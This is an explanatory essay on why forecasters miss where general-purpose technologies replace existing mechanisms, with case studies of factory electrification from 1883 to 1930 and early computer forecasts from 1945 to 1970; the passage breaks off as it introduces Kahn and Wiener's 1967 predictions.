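# Why forecasters miss where a general-purpose technology will replace existing complexity

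## Why the later uses of a general-purpose technology are hard to foresee

A general-purpose technology is one that many industries use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the usual examples. The Economist's *The AI boom* applied these three criteria to artificial intelligence (AI) and judged that it was meeting them. Economists mostly study such technologies for their effect on growth, while forecasters ask the more practical question of which products, machines and jobs the technology will turn up in, and in what order.

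Some of those uses are entirely new. In others, the technology replaces an older device or procedure that already worked well enough. Well-informed people have often failed to foresee these replacements, although they should be easier to predict than new uses because the job exists, customers already pay for it, and anyone can compare the cost and reliability of the old part and the new one.

In a musical box, a spring turns a brass cylinder set with pins that pluck the teeth of a steel comb, while a small spinning fan keeps the speed steady. The positions of the pins determine the tune, so a different tune needs a different set of pins. In a modern musical toy, a small programmable chip reads the notes from memory and sends them to a loudspeaker. The cylinder, comb and fan were the box's *existing complexity*, meaning the parts, linkages, rules or code that a product or organisation already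 uses to do a job. Together they formed a *dedicated mechanism*, a device built to do one thing. *Substitution* happens when a general component, here the chip, takes over that job. This substitution was hard to foresee because an engineer who knew only chips had no reason to think of musical boxes, and a maker of musical boxes had no reason to follow chips.

Once a substitution has begun, its course can be very regular. In *A simple substitution model of technological change*, Fisher and Pry (1971) assumed that a new method gains ground in proportion to both its own market share and the old method's remaining share. If s is the new method's share and t is time, then ds/dt = ks(1 − s), where k is a constant for each substitution. This gives an S-shaped curve, which two early readings are enough to determine. Suppose the new method has 5% of a market in one year and 10% two years later. It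 should reach 50% about six years after that, and 90% in about six more. Fisher and Pry found that their model fitted data on a wide variety of substitutions "remarkably well". But the forecaster needs those two early readings, so the formula applies only to a substitution that has already started and that someone is measuring, and it can't help predict which product comes next.

### A category that fits best in hindsight

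The three-part definition of a general-purpose technology comes from a 1995 paper by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse* (Bresnahan 2012) restates the three parts as wide use, a capacity for ongoing technical improvement, and complementary innovation in the sectors that apply the technology. Complementary innovations are further inventions without which the technology has little use in a given setting.

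In 2011, the economic historian Alexander Field objected to the category of general-purpose technologies. He pointed out that a felt-tipped pen is general-purpose but hardly matters to productivity, while the cotton gin had a single purpose and arguably large effects. He also doubted that steam, electricity and computing have enough history in common to share a label. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey answer these objections in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*.

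Bekar and colleagues reply with a stricter list of six characteristics. One of them, the lack of any close substitute, rules out the pen. They accept that the boundary is a matter of degree and that a technology crosses it gradually. The electronic computer clearly became a general-purpose technology between 1950 and 1990, but people can argue about exactly when.

That defence of the concept is fair for growth theory but weaker for forecasting, because a technology is classed as general-purpose on the basis of the uses it has accumulated, which are what a forecaster wants to know in advance. Bekar and colleagues do say that the potential of biotechnology and nanotechnology was clear early on, but they class the computer and the Internet as surprises. They also describe hydrogen fuel cells as having much of the same potential but not having become efficient enough to spread.

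Another drawback of the no-substitutes test is that it draws attention away from replacements. It relies on applications that nothing else could serve, such as electricity in a computer. The musical box is the opposite case, since its pins and comb played the tune perfectly well.

### Six sources of uncertainty

In *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996), the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued that writers on invention had focused too much on the question "Will it work?" The economist Joseph Schumpeter had assumed that the first successful innovation settles the large uncertainties and leaves the rest to imitators. Rosenberg thought that new uncertainties begin at that point, and he discussed six sources of them.

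People judge a technology by the version in front of them, and the first version is usually poor. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that a gas turbine for aircraft would have to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, against slightly over one pound for the engines then in use. Within a year the British were running one that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower. Early dismissals of the computer were also defensible as judgements of a room-sized machine with 18,000 vacuum tubes. Even when the laser worked, few people in 1960 had a use for its intense, narrow beam of light at a single wavelength. Charles Townes, who had published the theory of the laser with Arthur Schawlow in 1958, recalls in *The first laser* that many people called it "a solution looking for a problem".

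A use for an invention may also depend on the development of another invention. Rosenberg's example is the laser in telephony. By Townes's account, the patent department at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, at first refused to patent the laser because light waves "had never been of any importance to communications". The best transatlantic telephone cable of 1966 carried 138 conversations at once. The first fibre-optic one, which relied on lasers and came into use in 1988, could carry 40,000. Rosenberg says that to foresee this, the lawyers would have needed some sense of what optical fibre could become.

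The anecdote makes Bell seem less foresighted than it was. Nelson, Collins and Kaiser (2010), three veterans of the project, write in *Bell Labs and the ruby laser* that communication motivated the work from the start. In 1960 they and their colleagues sent laser pulses 25 miles between two Bell sites in New Jersey, and management made the test the focus of its October press release. Even the patent that Bell did file, in 1958, covered "masers and maser communication system", according to EE World's *Today in engineering history the laser is patented* (a maser is the laser's microwave forerunner).

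Scientists at Bell had the right use for the laser from the beginning, but for ten years they lacked a good medium to carry the light. Hecht (2009) describes their attempts in *Laser Evolution*. Open air proved problematic, so they tried hollow pipes with heaters at regular intervals, which made the air inside act as a lens. In 1970 the Corning Glass Works produced the first low-loss optical fibre, and in the same year researchers in Leningrad and at Bell got semiconductor lasers to run continuously at room temperature.

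Forecasters made a different mistake with radio, seeing a new system as an accessory to an old one. Guglielmo Marconi, its inventor, expected people to use it where they could not run a wire, chiefly between ships or from ship to shore. He pictured steamship companies, newspapers and navies sending private messages from point to point. As late as 1915 J. J. Carty, chief engineer of the New York Telephone Company, expected the wireless telephone to act "mainly as an extension of the wire system and a feeder to it". In the 1830s and 1840s, people had similarly thought of railways as feeders for canals, useful where the ground was too rough to dig one.

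Inventors also tend to start from a narrow problem. British engineers developed the steam engine to pump water out of flooded mines, and for a long time people saw it only as a pump. Doctors first prescribed beta-blockers for two heart conditions, irregular rhythm and angina. By the time Rosenberg wrote, doctors were prescribing them for more than twenty conditions, and had discovered most of these uses after the drugs went on sale.

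The uses hardest to anticipate are in other industries. Rosenberg suggests that the computer did at least as much for commercial aviation as the aviation industry's own research did. Supercomputers replaced much of the wind-tunnel testing, and simulators took over much of the training of new pilots. Somebody watching only the computer industry would have had little reason to think of either substitution. The laser also spread to other fields, including cloth cutting, printing and surgery. Hecht reports that Townes had expected only limited medical uses and was pleasantly surprised when surgeons began to save eyesight with it.

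The last of the six, and the least precise, as Rosenberg admits, is that somebody has to recognise a need. Marconi understood the physics of radio but did not foresee its use for entertainment. One future leader of the broadcasting industry could think of only one regular use for it, the Sunday sermon, because only preachers regularly addressed a mass public. David Sarnoff, a Russian immigrant with little schooling who went on to run the Radio Corporation of America, did picture radio bringing music and news into every household. But recognising a need was not always enough. Some American developers of the video recorder saw the home market as clearly as their Japanese rivals did, but according to Rosenberg, the Japanese firms also had justified confidence that they could reduce the cost.

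### Knowledge in other people's hands

Rosenberg lists the ways people go wrong but doesn't quite explain why nobody corrects them. Bresnahan suggests it is because the relevant facts are spread across different firms. He distinguishes what a firm knows about its own production, and what anyone can observe in existing markets, from "entrepreneurial knowledge", which is one firm's knowledge of another firm's or industry's business. Entrepreneurial knowledge is scarce, and the uses of a general component depend on it.

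A small model makes the cost of that scarcity visible. Let A be an invention that costs r to develop and earns V(A) by itself. If someone combines it with another invention, B, the pair earns an extra V(A,B), and A's inventor keeps a share λ of the extra. Let k be the probability, in the inventor's own estimate, that B can be found and will fit. The expected return on A is then

V(A) − r + λ · k · V(A,B).

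In an invented example, A costs 10 and would earn 8 alone. Combining it with B would add 20, of which A's inventor would keep half. With k at 10%, the inventor expects to lose 1 and gives up. With k at 50%, the same technology has an expected gain of 3, and the work goes ahead. Bresnahan assumes that k rises once B is on the market and others can study it, and that before then the overlap may be "unknowable", because even two firms talking in good faith would be discussing things that neither has made.

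A substitution can be hard to foresee even when the product that will receive the new component is already on sale, because the product's maker and the component's designer each know only some of the relevant facts. The maker of a musical box knows how many pins it needs, what they cost to set and how often the comb breaks. A chip designer cannot learn these things by looking at the finished box in a shop, and the maker may have no idea what a chip will cost in five years. Both can therefore miss a replacement that would be obvious to someone who had all of these facts.

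### How far the evidence goes

Rosenberg calls the evidence "anecdotal" and restricts it to technologies that went on to have large economic consequences. This leaves out inventions whose uses everybody foresaw, and inventions that were expected to be important but found no use. The economist Luc Soete, replying to Rosenberg in the same volume, suspected that the technologies historians remember are the ones that surprised people. He also doubted that uncertainty is equally deep in every field. Drug research proceeds largely by trial and error, whereas chip designers follow a fairly straight engineering path. Rosenberg's cases show that capable people can miss very large uses, but not how often this happens.

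The laser also provides some evidence that later uses can be foreseen. When Theodore Maiman, who built the first one, announced it in July 1960, he listed five expected uses: amplifying light, probing matter, communicating in space, adding communication channels, and concentrating light for chemistry, industry and medicine. Hecht calls the list prophetic, and it has held up. But categories such as "industry and medicine" are too broad to have warned a manufacturer of record players or shop tills. Maiman was also more cautious than the press. Science writers had hailed the laser for drilling metal and transmitting television, but Maiman (1967), in *Laser applications*, thought the publicity "somewhat misleading" and stressed the laser's value to scientists.

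Rosenberg says the uses of the laser and electricity were hard to foresee partly because neither was an obvious substitute for anything that already existed. If so, a more serious limit of the account is that it should apply less where there is an obvious predecessor. With radio, Marconi and Carty saw that wireless could do the work of a wire where wires could not go, but they missed the new use, broadcasting. This supports the common intuition that replacement is easier to predict than new uses.

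Whether a technology looks like an obvious substitute depends on where one stands. In 1960 the laser had no predecessor as a device, but it soon had several in particular uses, including the surgeon's blade and the cloth cutter's knife. People who worked with those tools could see the substitution much more easily than people in the laboratory, for whom it was hard to see.

### Four questions that forecasts run together

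The question of whether a technology will work gets the most attention, and the turbine committee of 1940 answered it incorrectly. Where people will use the technology is a separate question. Marconi had a working radio but misjudged its market, while Bell's physicists correctly predicted both that the laser would work and that it would be used in communications.

They still could not predict when. The date depended on a kind of glass that nobody had yet made, and 28 years passed between the 25-mile test and the first transatlantic fibre cable. Electric power took about 40 years to show up clearly in factory productivity. Delay can also come from people who resist a technology because they stand to lose from it or simply disapprove. The economic historian Joel Mokyr added this source of uncertainty to the original list in a second reply to Rosenberg.

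Forecasters rarely ask who will notice when a new technology replaces an old one. Bekar and colleagues count the laser as a general-purpose technology, yet they find none of the economy-wide disruption that usually accompanies one. They attribute this to lasers fitting into the existing economy without major restructuring. Replacing a part inside a product often requires no major restructuring either. When a chip replaces the mechanism in a musical toy, the buyer hears the same tune, the shop sells the toy from the same shelf, and the person most likely to discover the chip is whoever opens the case to repair it.

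## Electric motors in factories, 1883 to 1930

The first electric motors in factories replaced only the steam engine or water wheel. They turned the same shafts, and the belts and machines stayed where they were. American manufacturers then took about forty years to give most machines their own motors, and much of the gain in output came only with that change. Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) reconstructs the process from engineering journals and the proceedings of technical societies, so it covers what engineers expected as well as what they installed.

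### The line-shaft factory

In most nineteenth-century American factories, one steam engine or water wheel powered every machine. It turned line shafts, iron or steel rods about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried power between floors through holes in the ceilings. On each floor, more belts ran from the line shaft to shorter parallel rods, called countershafts, and from those down to the machines. To start a machine, the operator pulled a lever that shifted its belt from an idling pulley to a driving one.

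The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order the work called for. All the shafting turned from morning to night, even if only a few machines were in use, and one broken line shaft could stop a whole room. A large plant had thousands of feet of belts and shafting, and operators had to fill the oilers, align the belts and shorten them as they stretched. Estimates of the share of the engine's power used just to turn the shafts ranged from about a third to three-quarters. The belts also blocked the light, kept greasy dust in the air and left no room for overhead cranes.

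Engineers knew these faults well, but the system worked, and manufacturers had already paid for it.

### A motor in place of the engine

Manufacturers probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883, the year after Thomas Edison began selling electric power. Most early motors produced less than one horsepower. In 1885 Frank Sprague introduced reliable larger motors, and by late 1886 about 250 of them were running in American cities.

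Devine calls the earliest arrangement *electric line shaft drive*. A motor replaced the engine, but all the shafts, belts and pulleys remained. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the new motors stood in the basement near the engines they had replaced, and one of them drove 1,200 looms through the old shafting.

The engineer Louis Bell compared the costs in a lecture to the Franklin Institute in January 1891. His figures appear in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, a longer, 1982 version of Devine's study. A small steam engine burned 7 to 10 pounds of coal for each horsepower-hour, and a very large one as little as 1.5 pounds. A power company could therefore run a large engine, sell the current at a profit and still undercut a workshop's small engine. At the common price of $6 per horsepower per month, a workshop could buy five horsepower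 for the wages of the man who would otherwise have tended its engine. Bell described electricity as "an enormously powerful and convenient means of transferring power", but he thought it would pay large users only where it could bring in cheap power from a distance, because a large factory already had an efficient engine.

Bell's arithmetic was sound, but Bell compared only the costs of turning a line shaft and assumed that the shaft would stay. The electrical manufacturers Westinghouse and Siemens-Halske made the same assumption in 1893 when they bid to power a new textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina. Both proposed to generate current at the river, send it across a canal and turn the mill's line shafts with large motors. In effect, they were offering to replace a thousand-foot cable. Devine points out that this seemed sensible at the time because it improved a familiar system by changing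 only how the shafts were driven. Some older plants never went further, and a shoe factory in Maine ran its line shafts from electric motors until 1962.

### Shorter shafts

In 1891 H. C. Spaulding, a mechanical engineer, told the American Society of Mechanical Engineers that manufacturers were confusing two uses of electricity. They saw that it could carry power to a factory, but not that it could distribute power within one. Spaulding proposed dividing the machines into groups, each with a short line shaft and its own motor, an arrangement called *group drive*.

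The first large example was probably General Electric's own works in Schenectady, New York, where 43 motors turned 5,260 feet of shafting, or about 120 feet each. General Electric made motors and also ran nearly twelve acres of workshops, so it had knowledge of another industry's business, which Bresnahan thinks is usually scarce. One of its salesmen, S. B. Paine, then bid to equip the South Carolina mill with seventeen ceiling motors, each driving a group of machines. He promised less airborne dirt, no sparks among the cotton lint and no loss of floor space. His bid was the most expensive, but the mill's owners accepted it.

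Group drive also made new kinds of building practical. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Middletown, Connecticut, with workshops in six wings at right angles to the main building. Driving the shafts in those wings from a shaft in the main building would have been very troublesome.

Much of the argument for group drive was still about energy. In 1895 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, explained that even the busiest tools stood idle for at least 25% of working hours, and large or special ones often for 50 to 75%. With group drive, a factory could stop the shafts that nobody was using. The Morris Safe Company, which moved from belts and shafting to group drive that year, estimated that it was burning 20 to 25% less coal.

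### A motor for every machine

Spaulding ended the 1891 paper by saying that a printing house could already be equipped "without using a hanger, line shaft, or belt", because each press could have its own motor. Devine calls this arrangement *unit drive*.

The US Government Printing Office had given presses their own motors by 1899, when its chief electrician, W. H. Tapley, published measurements comparing this arrangement with group drive. With 13 presses running, group drive used 0.553 watt-hours per impression and separate motors used 0.485, a saving of 12%. With only five running, group drive used more than 0.83 watt-hours per impression and separate motors still used 0.485, so the saving rose to about 42%.

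Most engineers of the 1890s advised against unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, for all but the largest machines. In 1895 C. E. Emery called a motor for every tool an "extreme view", with good reason. If ten machines each need up to 2 horsepower but rarely all at once, one 4-horsepower motor might serve the group, whereas separate motors would need a total of 20 horsepower. In practice, unit drive often required five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, and small motors cost more per horsepower.

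By 1904 most observers expected unit drive to win for large tools. The engineer G. S. Dunn was also "perfectly confident" that it would soon spread to very small machines. At the same discussion, F. B. Duncan was more concerned that toolmakers had designed their machines for belts and pulleys. He wanted "a complete re-design of present machine tools with motor operation alone in view". That year, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30% of their products for unit drive. As late as 1928, a textbook described building the motor into the tool as only a "trend".

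The supply of electricity also had to change. The alternating-current motor, which Westinghouse began selling in 1892, was smaller, simpler and cheaper than the direct-current motor, but its speed was hard to vary. This mattered less as factories bought more specialised machines, which each worked within a narrow range of speeds. In 1909 factories still generated the current for 64% of their motor capacity, but by 1919 power companies were supplying 57% of it.

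In 1926, F. H. Penney of General Electric still recommended group drive for many uses. But Penney thought it hard to choose between group drive and individual motors without knowing all the operating conditions, and conceded that individual motors seemed to be more common in newly installed equipment.

Spaulding showed the most foresight. The forecast about printing came true within a few years, but unit drive became the most common system only around 1920, almost thirty years after the paper. Dunn was right about small machines, though "soon" turned out to be well over a decade. Duncan gave no date but identified one of the things the change would depend on, which would have been more useful to a manufacturer deciding when to invest. Emery was wrong about the eventual outcome but largely right about costs in 1895. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path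 of Measured Productivity Growth*, calls the enthusiasts' mistake "technological presbyopia", or long-sightedness, because they see the distant future clearly and the obstacles just ahead of them poorly. These engineers are also not a fair sample of opinion in industry, since, as Devine says, people who argued for unit drive at technical meetings were probably well ahead of ordinary practice.

### What the statistics could show

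The overall growth of electric drive was much more regular than the debate about it. The table uses Devine's figures to show electric motors' share of all the horsepower available for driving machinery in American factories. The last column is calculated with Fisher and Pry's substitution formula, using only the 1899 and 1909 figures.

| Year | Actual electric share | Share the formula gives |
|---|---:|---:|
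| 1899 | 4.8% | (used as input) |
| 1909 | 24.7% | (used as input) |
| 1919 | 53.1% | 68% |
| 1929 | 78.4% | 93% |

A forecaster in 1909 would have been right that electricity would take most of the market, but about three years early for 1919 and seven years early for 1929. That would still have been a respectable forecast, and a steam engine maker relying on its own orders might have done worse. The capacity of steam engines that drove machinery directly grew by half between 1899 and 1909, even as their share fell from 81% to 65%.

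However, the electric share does not measure how factories used their motors. A mill with one large motor in the basement and a factory with a motor on every machine could both count as fully electric. Nobody collected comprehensive figures on how factories distributed their power, so Devine dated the rise of unit drive from indirect signs such as textbooks, machine tool design and the falling average size of motors. The share also overstates the later growth, because unit drive needs several times as much motor capacity for the same work.

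### The coal bill and the output

Early sellers of electric drive promised to reduce the customer's coal bill. An engineer at the Crocker-Wheeler Electric Company recalled in 1901 that the firm had promised to save factories 20 to 60% of their coal. Customers then found they were making "other savings than those that had been promised".

Those other savings were much larger. Fuel or purchased power usually made up between 0.5 and 3% of the cost of making a product, so even a drastic cut hardly affected the total. According to Crocker's 1901 summary of manufacturers' reports, factories that had installed electric drive often increased output by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers, and no extra expense except perhaps for materials.

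A hypothetical factory with annual costs of $100,000 shows the difference in scale. It spends $50,000 on materials, $3,000 on energy (the top of the range) and $47,000 on everything else, including wages, buildings and machines. If output rises by 20%, materials rise to $60,000, while energy and other costs stay at $50,000 in total. The factory now spends $110,000 on goods that would have cost $120,000 to make the old way, a saving of $10,000.

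| Effect in the illustrative factory | Calculation | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---:|
| Coal saving, lowest promise | 20% of $3,000 | $600 |
| Coal saving, highest promise | 60% of $3,000 | $1,800 |
| Output up 20% | $120,000 − $110,000 | $10,000 |
| Output up 30% | $130,000 − $115,000 | $15,000 |

If energy were only 0.5% of costs, the coal saving would be $100 to $300. The example leaves out the price of the motors and assumes the factory can sell the extra goods. But it explains why S. M. Vauclain, superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works, said in 1901 that he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power as shafts and belts.

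Some engineers had recognised this earlier. At a meeting of electrical engineers in 1895, Oberlin Smith said that motors had such other advantages that it hardly mattered whether they changed power use by 5, 10 or 20%. By then, a cotton manufacturer in Pawtucket, Rhode Island, had reported an increase in output of more than 25%.

The extra output had several causes. Manufacturers no longer had to line machines up with shafts, so they could place them in the order of the work and move them when the work changed. The Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same building. Overhead cranes could now travel anywhere in a plant, which sped up loading, a step that often took longer than the cutting. One speaker at the 1895 meeting correctly predicted how much time the cranes would save. Individual motors also kept machines at a steadier speed than belts, which slipped under load.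 These benefits would all have appeared in the accounts under headings other than energy.

The reported gains of 20 to 30% are still probably somewhat too high. They came from satisfied customers and from people in the trade, including Crocker, who had co-founded the motor manufacturer Crocker-Wheeler. Firms that build a new factory also tend to make other improvements, so electric motors may not account for the whole gain.

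*Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) measures the effect more carefully, using state reports on North Carolina cotton mills between 1905 and 1926. Damron compared mills before and after they adopted electricity, using mills that had not switched as a benchmark, to remove the effect of lasting differences between mills, such as better management. Electrification raised output per worker by about 10% and total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the measured inputs together (here workers, spindles and horsepower), by 9%. In the illustrative factory, 9% more output from the same workers and machines would be worth $4,500 a year. That is less than half of the lowest figure based on Crocker's reports, but two and a half times the largest promised coal saving.

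Damron also tested some of the proposed explanations. Electrified mills had more spindles and more horsepower per worker, but these accounted for little of the gain. The mills were no more likely to run night shifts, and the value of their output per pound of cotton did not rise significantly. Damron concludes that rearranging the factory must have mattered most. That inference is reasonable, but it rests partly on ruling out other explanations, because the state reports did not describe the layout of the mills or distinguish group drive from unit drive.

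### Which industries went first

According to Devine, the first industries to adopt motors were printing, clothing and textiles. In 1889 printing and publishing had over a quarter of the motor capacity in American manufacturing. *The Dynamo & the Computer* (David, 1990) instead lists tobacco, fabricated metals, transport equipment and electrical machinery.

The lists differ because they describe different changes. Devine's industries were the first to use motors, generally to turn existing shafts, and their choice depended on how well the motor suited the work. Dirt and uneven speed spoil cloth and print, and a motor was cleaner and steadier than a steam engine. Bell's arithmetic also favoured electricity for customers such as a printer who needed only ten horsepower. In 1890 the Boston Bank Note and Lithograph Company ran its whole press room from one ten-horsepower motor that occupied less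 than 18 cubic feet. A steam engine for the same work would have filled 10 to 15 times as much space.

The industries on David's list had the best opportunity to build whole factories around electric power because they were among the fastest-growing in the early twentieth century, and were putting up new buildings while others were still using their old ones. A firm with a sound building full of shafts has already paid for it, so it gains by replacing the plant only when the old running costs exceed the full cost of a new plant, including the building. That condition doesn't apply to a firm that needs another factory anyway.

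Several of Devine's examples also fit David's pattern, including General Electric, which made electrical machinery, and Baldwin, which made locomotives. Power companies likewise found it easier to win customers who were building new plants than those who already generated their own electricity. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company began lending motors to manufacturers and providing the engineering work for free.

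A forecaster in 1890 would therefore have needed to know which trades most valued cleanliness, steady speed and small amounts of power. By 1905, knowing which industries were about to build new factories would have been more useful. Textile makers, for example, were among the first to use motors, yet only 5% of the cotton mills in Damron's data used electricity in 1905, rising to 83% by 1926.

### Why productivity rose so late

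For about three decades before the end of the First World War, output in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, found that this growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups. The exception was transport equipment, where growth had already been exceptional in the decade before 1919, as one might expect of an industry that built electrified plants early.

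David became interested in the delay because economists in the late 1980s could not find the benefits of computers in the productivity figures. He writes in *Computer and Dynamo* that people in 1900 might have said that electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the economic statistics".

In David's explanation, replacing a serviceable plant did not pay, so many firms added motors to their existing equipment. With group drive, they often bought motors but kept much of the shafting, which increased a factory's capital without changing how it worked. In addition, electricity prices fell substantially in real terms only after about 1914 to 1917, as large regional power companies replaced small local ones. When investment was strong in the 1920s, firms could finally build new single-storey factories with a motor on each machine.

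Part of the delay follows from arithmetic. If every factory that switches saves the same fraction of its costs, productivity across the industry grows fastest around the time when the most factories are switching. By Fisher and Pry's formula, a new method gains share more than five times as fast at 50% of the market (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25) as at 5% (0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475). Productivity growth peaks slightly after the halfway point, because average costs are lower by then and the same saving is a larger percentage of them. David uses a similar result to argue against expecting the largest gains early. But he also warns against reading too much into the timing of the 1920s surge, which began as electricity passed 50%, since a similar coincidence elsewhere need not have the same cause.

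Damron's data support much of this account. Mills that relied entirely on electricity were considerably more productive than those that combined it with steam or water, although better management may explain part of the difference. In other industries, established plants that switched between 1915 and 1920 gained less than a simple comparison of electric and non-electric plants suggests, perhaps because their buildings limited what they could rearrange.

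Damron also found obstacles that David's account does not emphasise. Corporations were more likely to electrify than partnerships or individual owners, probably because they could raise money more easily. Factories near a hydroelectric plant were also more likely to electrify, but only within 30 kilometres. An owner outside the network might have understood unit drive and still been unable to afford it.

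Electricity was only one cause of the surge. David and Wright give nearly equal weight to the labour market. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers became more selective, workers changed jobs less often, and firms had more reason to use labour efficiently. Henry Ford's assembly methods also spread in the same years. Damron cites estimates that electrification accounted for between a quarter and a half of the decade's productivity growth in manufacturing.

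Economists use electricity as a model of a general-purpose technology, but some question the label. David and Wright worry that lists of such technologies have become too long, and suggest that some entries are branches of others or combinations of several technologies. Moser and Nicholas (2004), in *Was Electricity a General Purpose Technology?*, used historical patent citations to challenge electricity's own place on these lists. Patents cite the earlier inventions they build on, so if electricity prompted inventions across the economy, patents in many different fields should cite electrical ones.

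Patent citations are good evidence about the complementary inventions that the definition requires, but weaker evidence about factories, because much of the benefit there came from changes that didn't need a patent. For example, the Government Printing Office put 40 more presses on the same floor once the shafts were gone, which took no new invention.

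## Forecasts of the computer's uses, 1945 to 1970

The engineers who argued over electric drive had a working motor and could ask where to put it. Forecasting the computer's uses after 1945 was harder because the computers of the time were obsolete within a few years. The forecasters' poor reputation today rests largely on two remarks, one attributed to the president of IBM and the other made by a computer designer at Harvard.

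### A market for five computers

Rosenberg writes that the prevailing view before 1950 was that a few computers could probably meet world demand, and that Thomas Watson senior, the president of IBM, rejected the idea of a large market. IBM was the leading maker of punched-card machines, which offices used to sort and add up records. Watson supposedly said in 1943 that there was a world market for about five computers, but historians dispute the quotation, according to TechRadar's *7 tech predictions that were way off the mark*.

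Writers have also credited Howard Aiken, who designed Harvard's first large automatic calculator, with saying that the world needed perhaps a dozen computers, or six, or even two or three. Cohen (1998), in *Howard Aiken on the number of computers needed for the nation*, found documents showing that Aiken did once say one or two would be enough, but only for a special kind of use.

Low numbers made sense for ENIAC, which engineers in Philadelphia completed for the US Army in 1945. The machine filled a room and had 18,000 vacuum tubes, glass devices that switch electric currents and eventually burn out. If a tube lasts L hours on average and tubes fail at random, a machine with N tubes will run for about L/N hours before one fails. The table assumes, for illustration, that a tube lasts 10,000 hours. The tube counts for the two later machines come from *A New History of Modern Computing* (Haigh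 and Ceruzzi, 2021).

| Machine | Vacuum tubes | Average time until a tube fails |
|---|---:|---:|
| ENIAC (1945) | 18,000 | 33 minutes |
| Univac (1951) | 5,400 | 1 hour 51 minutes |
| LGP-30 (1956) | 113 | 88 hours |

ENIAC was also awkward to use. Haigh and Ceruzzi describe it as a kit of forty modules from which the staff assembled a different computer for each problem. Few organisations had problems worth that much trouble. By 1956 a customer could buy the LGP-30, a computer that looked like an oversized office desk, for $30,000, and its makers sold more than 400. A forecaster who correctly thought the world needed only a few ENIACs was still mistaken to expect later computers to resemble it.

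The way ENIAC was used gave some indication that computers would be used for more than their original purpose. The Army wanted it for calculating artillery firing tables, but these took up only about 15% of the machine's productive time. Scientists used much of the rest to help design nuclear weapons, predict the weather and model supersonic airflow.

### Aiken's department store

In a lecture in the mid-1950s, Aiken said that if a machine designed to solve differential equations had the same "basic logics" as one designed to make out bills for a department store, it would be "the most amazing coincidence I have ever encountered". Cook (2021) dates the remark to 1955 in *Differential Equations and Department Stores*, while *Bessie*, a chapter on Aiken's Harvard machine in the history *Reckoners*, dates it to 1956.

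Some readers have taken Aiken's remark as a blunder. The mathematician Alan Turing had already shown in 1936 that a single programmable machine could, given unlimited time and storage, do the work of any more specialised machine of the same kind. But Copeland (2004), in *Unfair to Aiken*, argues that these readers overlooked that Aiken was talking about practical design. Scientific work puts a small amount of data through complex processing, while business work puts a large amount through simple processing, so a machine built mainly for science is far from ideal for business.

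Haigh and Ceruzzi write that Aiken could not imagine one design serving both purposes, but that J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, who had designed ENIAC, knew better and built the Univac. General Electric first printed pay cheques with a Univac on 15 October 1954, before Aiken's lecture.

That date also supports Aiken's defence, since he can hardly have meant that a computer could not do such work. The early Univac had the weakness he described. Its first printer printed about ten characters a second, so printing 200 characters for each of 10,000 employees would take more than 55 hours, however quickly the machine calculated the amounts. General Electric considered the speed of computing "of tertiary importance", and customers valued the Univac mainly for storing records on magnetic tape.

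Copeland's reading is more convincing, but the remark soon failed as a forecast. By 1955 IBM had built one computer for science, the 701, and another for business, the 702. In 1964 it announced System/360, a single family of computers designed for both.

The Univac that ran General Electric's payroll was also a substitute. It replaced the punched-card machines that had done the job for years and the staff who tended them, carrying decks of cards from one machine to the next.

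### Expectations after 1950

A few quotations cannot show what most people expected of the computer. To find out, Steven Schnaars and Sergio Carvalho read what was published about its prospects between the mid-1940s and 1964. In their 2004 study, which the IT History Society's *The future of computers ain't what it used to be* summarises, they compared the hypothesis that nobody foresaw the computer's potential with the hypothesis that most market forecasts are far too optimistic.

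Neither hypothesis fitted the whole period. Published forecasts were pessimistic in the 1940s, wildly optimistic for most of the 1950s, and realistic from 1958. Schnaars and Carvalho concluded that it was only before 1950 that experts failed to foresee how computers would change people's lives. After that, expectations soared, but sales soared too, so the forecasters were not embarrassed. About twenty years after Watson's supposed remark of 1943, his son and successor at IBM said there seemed to be no real limit to the industry's growth.

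Edmund Berkeley, who had spent ten months in Aiken's laboratory, was already optimistic about computers in the 1940s. In *Giant Brains; or, Machines That Think* (1949), he told general readers that computers would serve science, business and government, doing "the work of hundreds of human beings for the wages of a dozen". He also warned that many factories, mines and farms would need far fewer workers. The machines he described were obsolete within a few years, but an essay in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing journal, traces the pattern of later writing about a coming computer revolution back to his book.

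The published record probably exaggerates the optimism of the 1950s, since people with something to sell had more reason to write than people who doubted that computers would matter. *Chromium Plated Tabulator* recounts how salesmen and other enthusiasts marketed the computer as a revolution in industrial management while it still depended on punched-card systems. In the late 1960s the consulting firm McKinsey reported that computers' technical progress in American business was "outrunning expectations" while the economic payoff from new applications was losing momentum (quoted in Ensmenger 2009, *From Computer Operators to Operating Systems*). American factories had a similar experience when they bought electric motors but kept their line shafts.

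The study by Schnaars and Carvalho is good evidence that some people foresaw the rise of the computer. But it deals mainly with how large a market people expected, and a forecaster can predict sales correctly without knowing which products and procedures the computer will replace.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, published more specific forecasts in *The Year 2000*. They listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked a panel to judge how many had happened.

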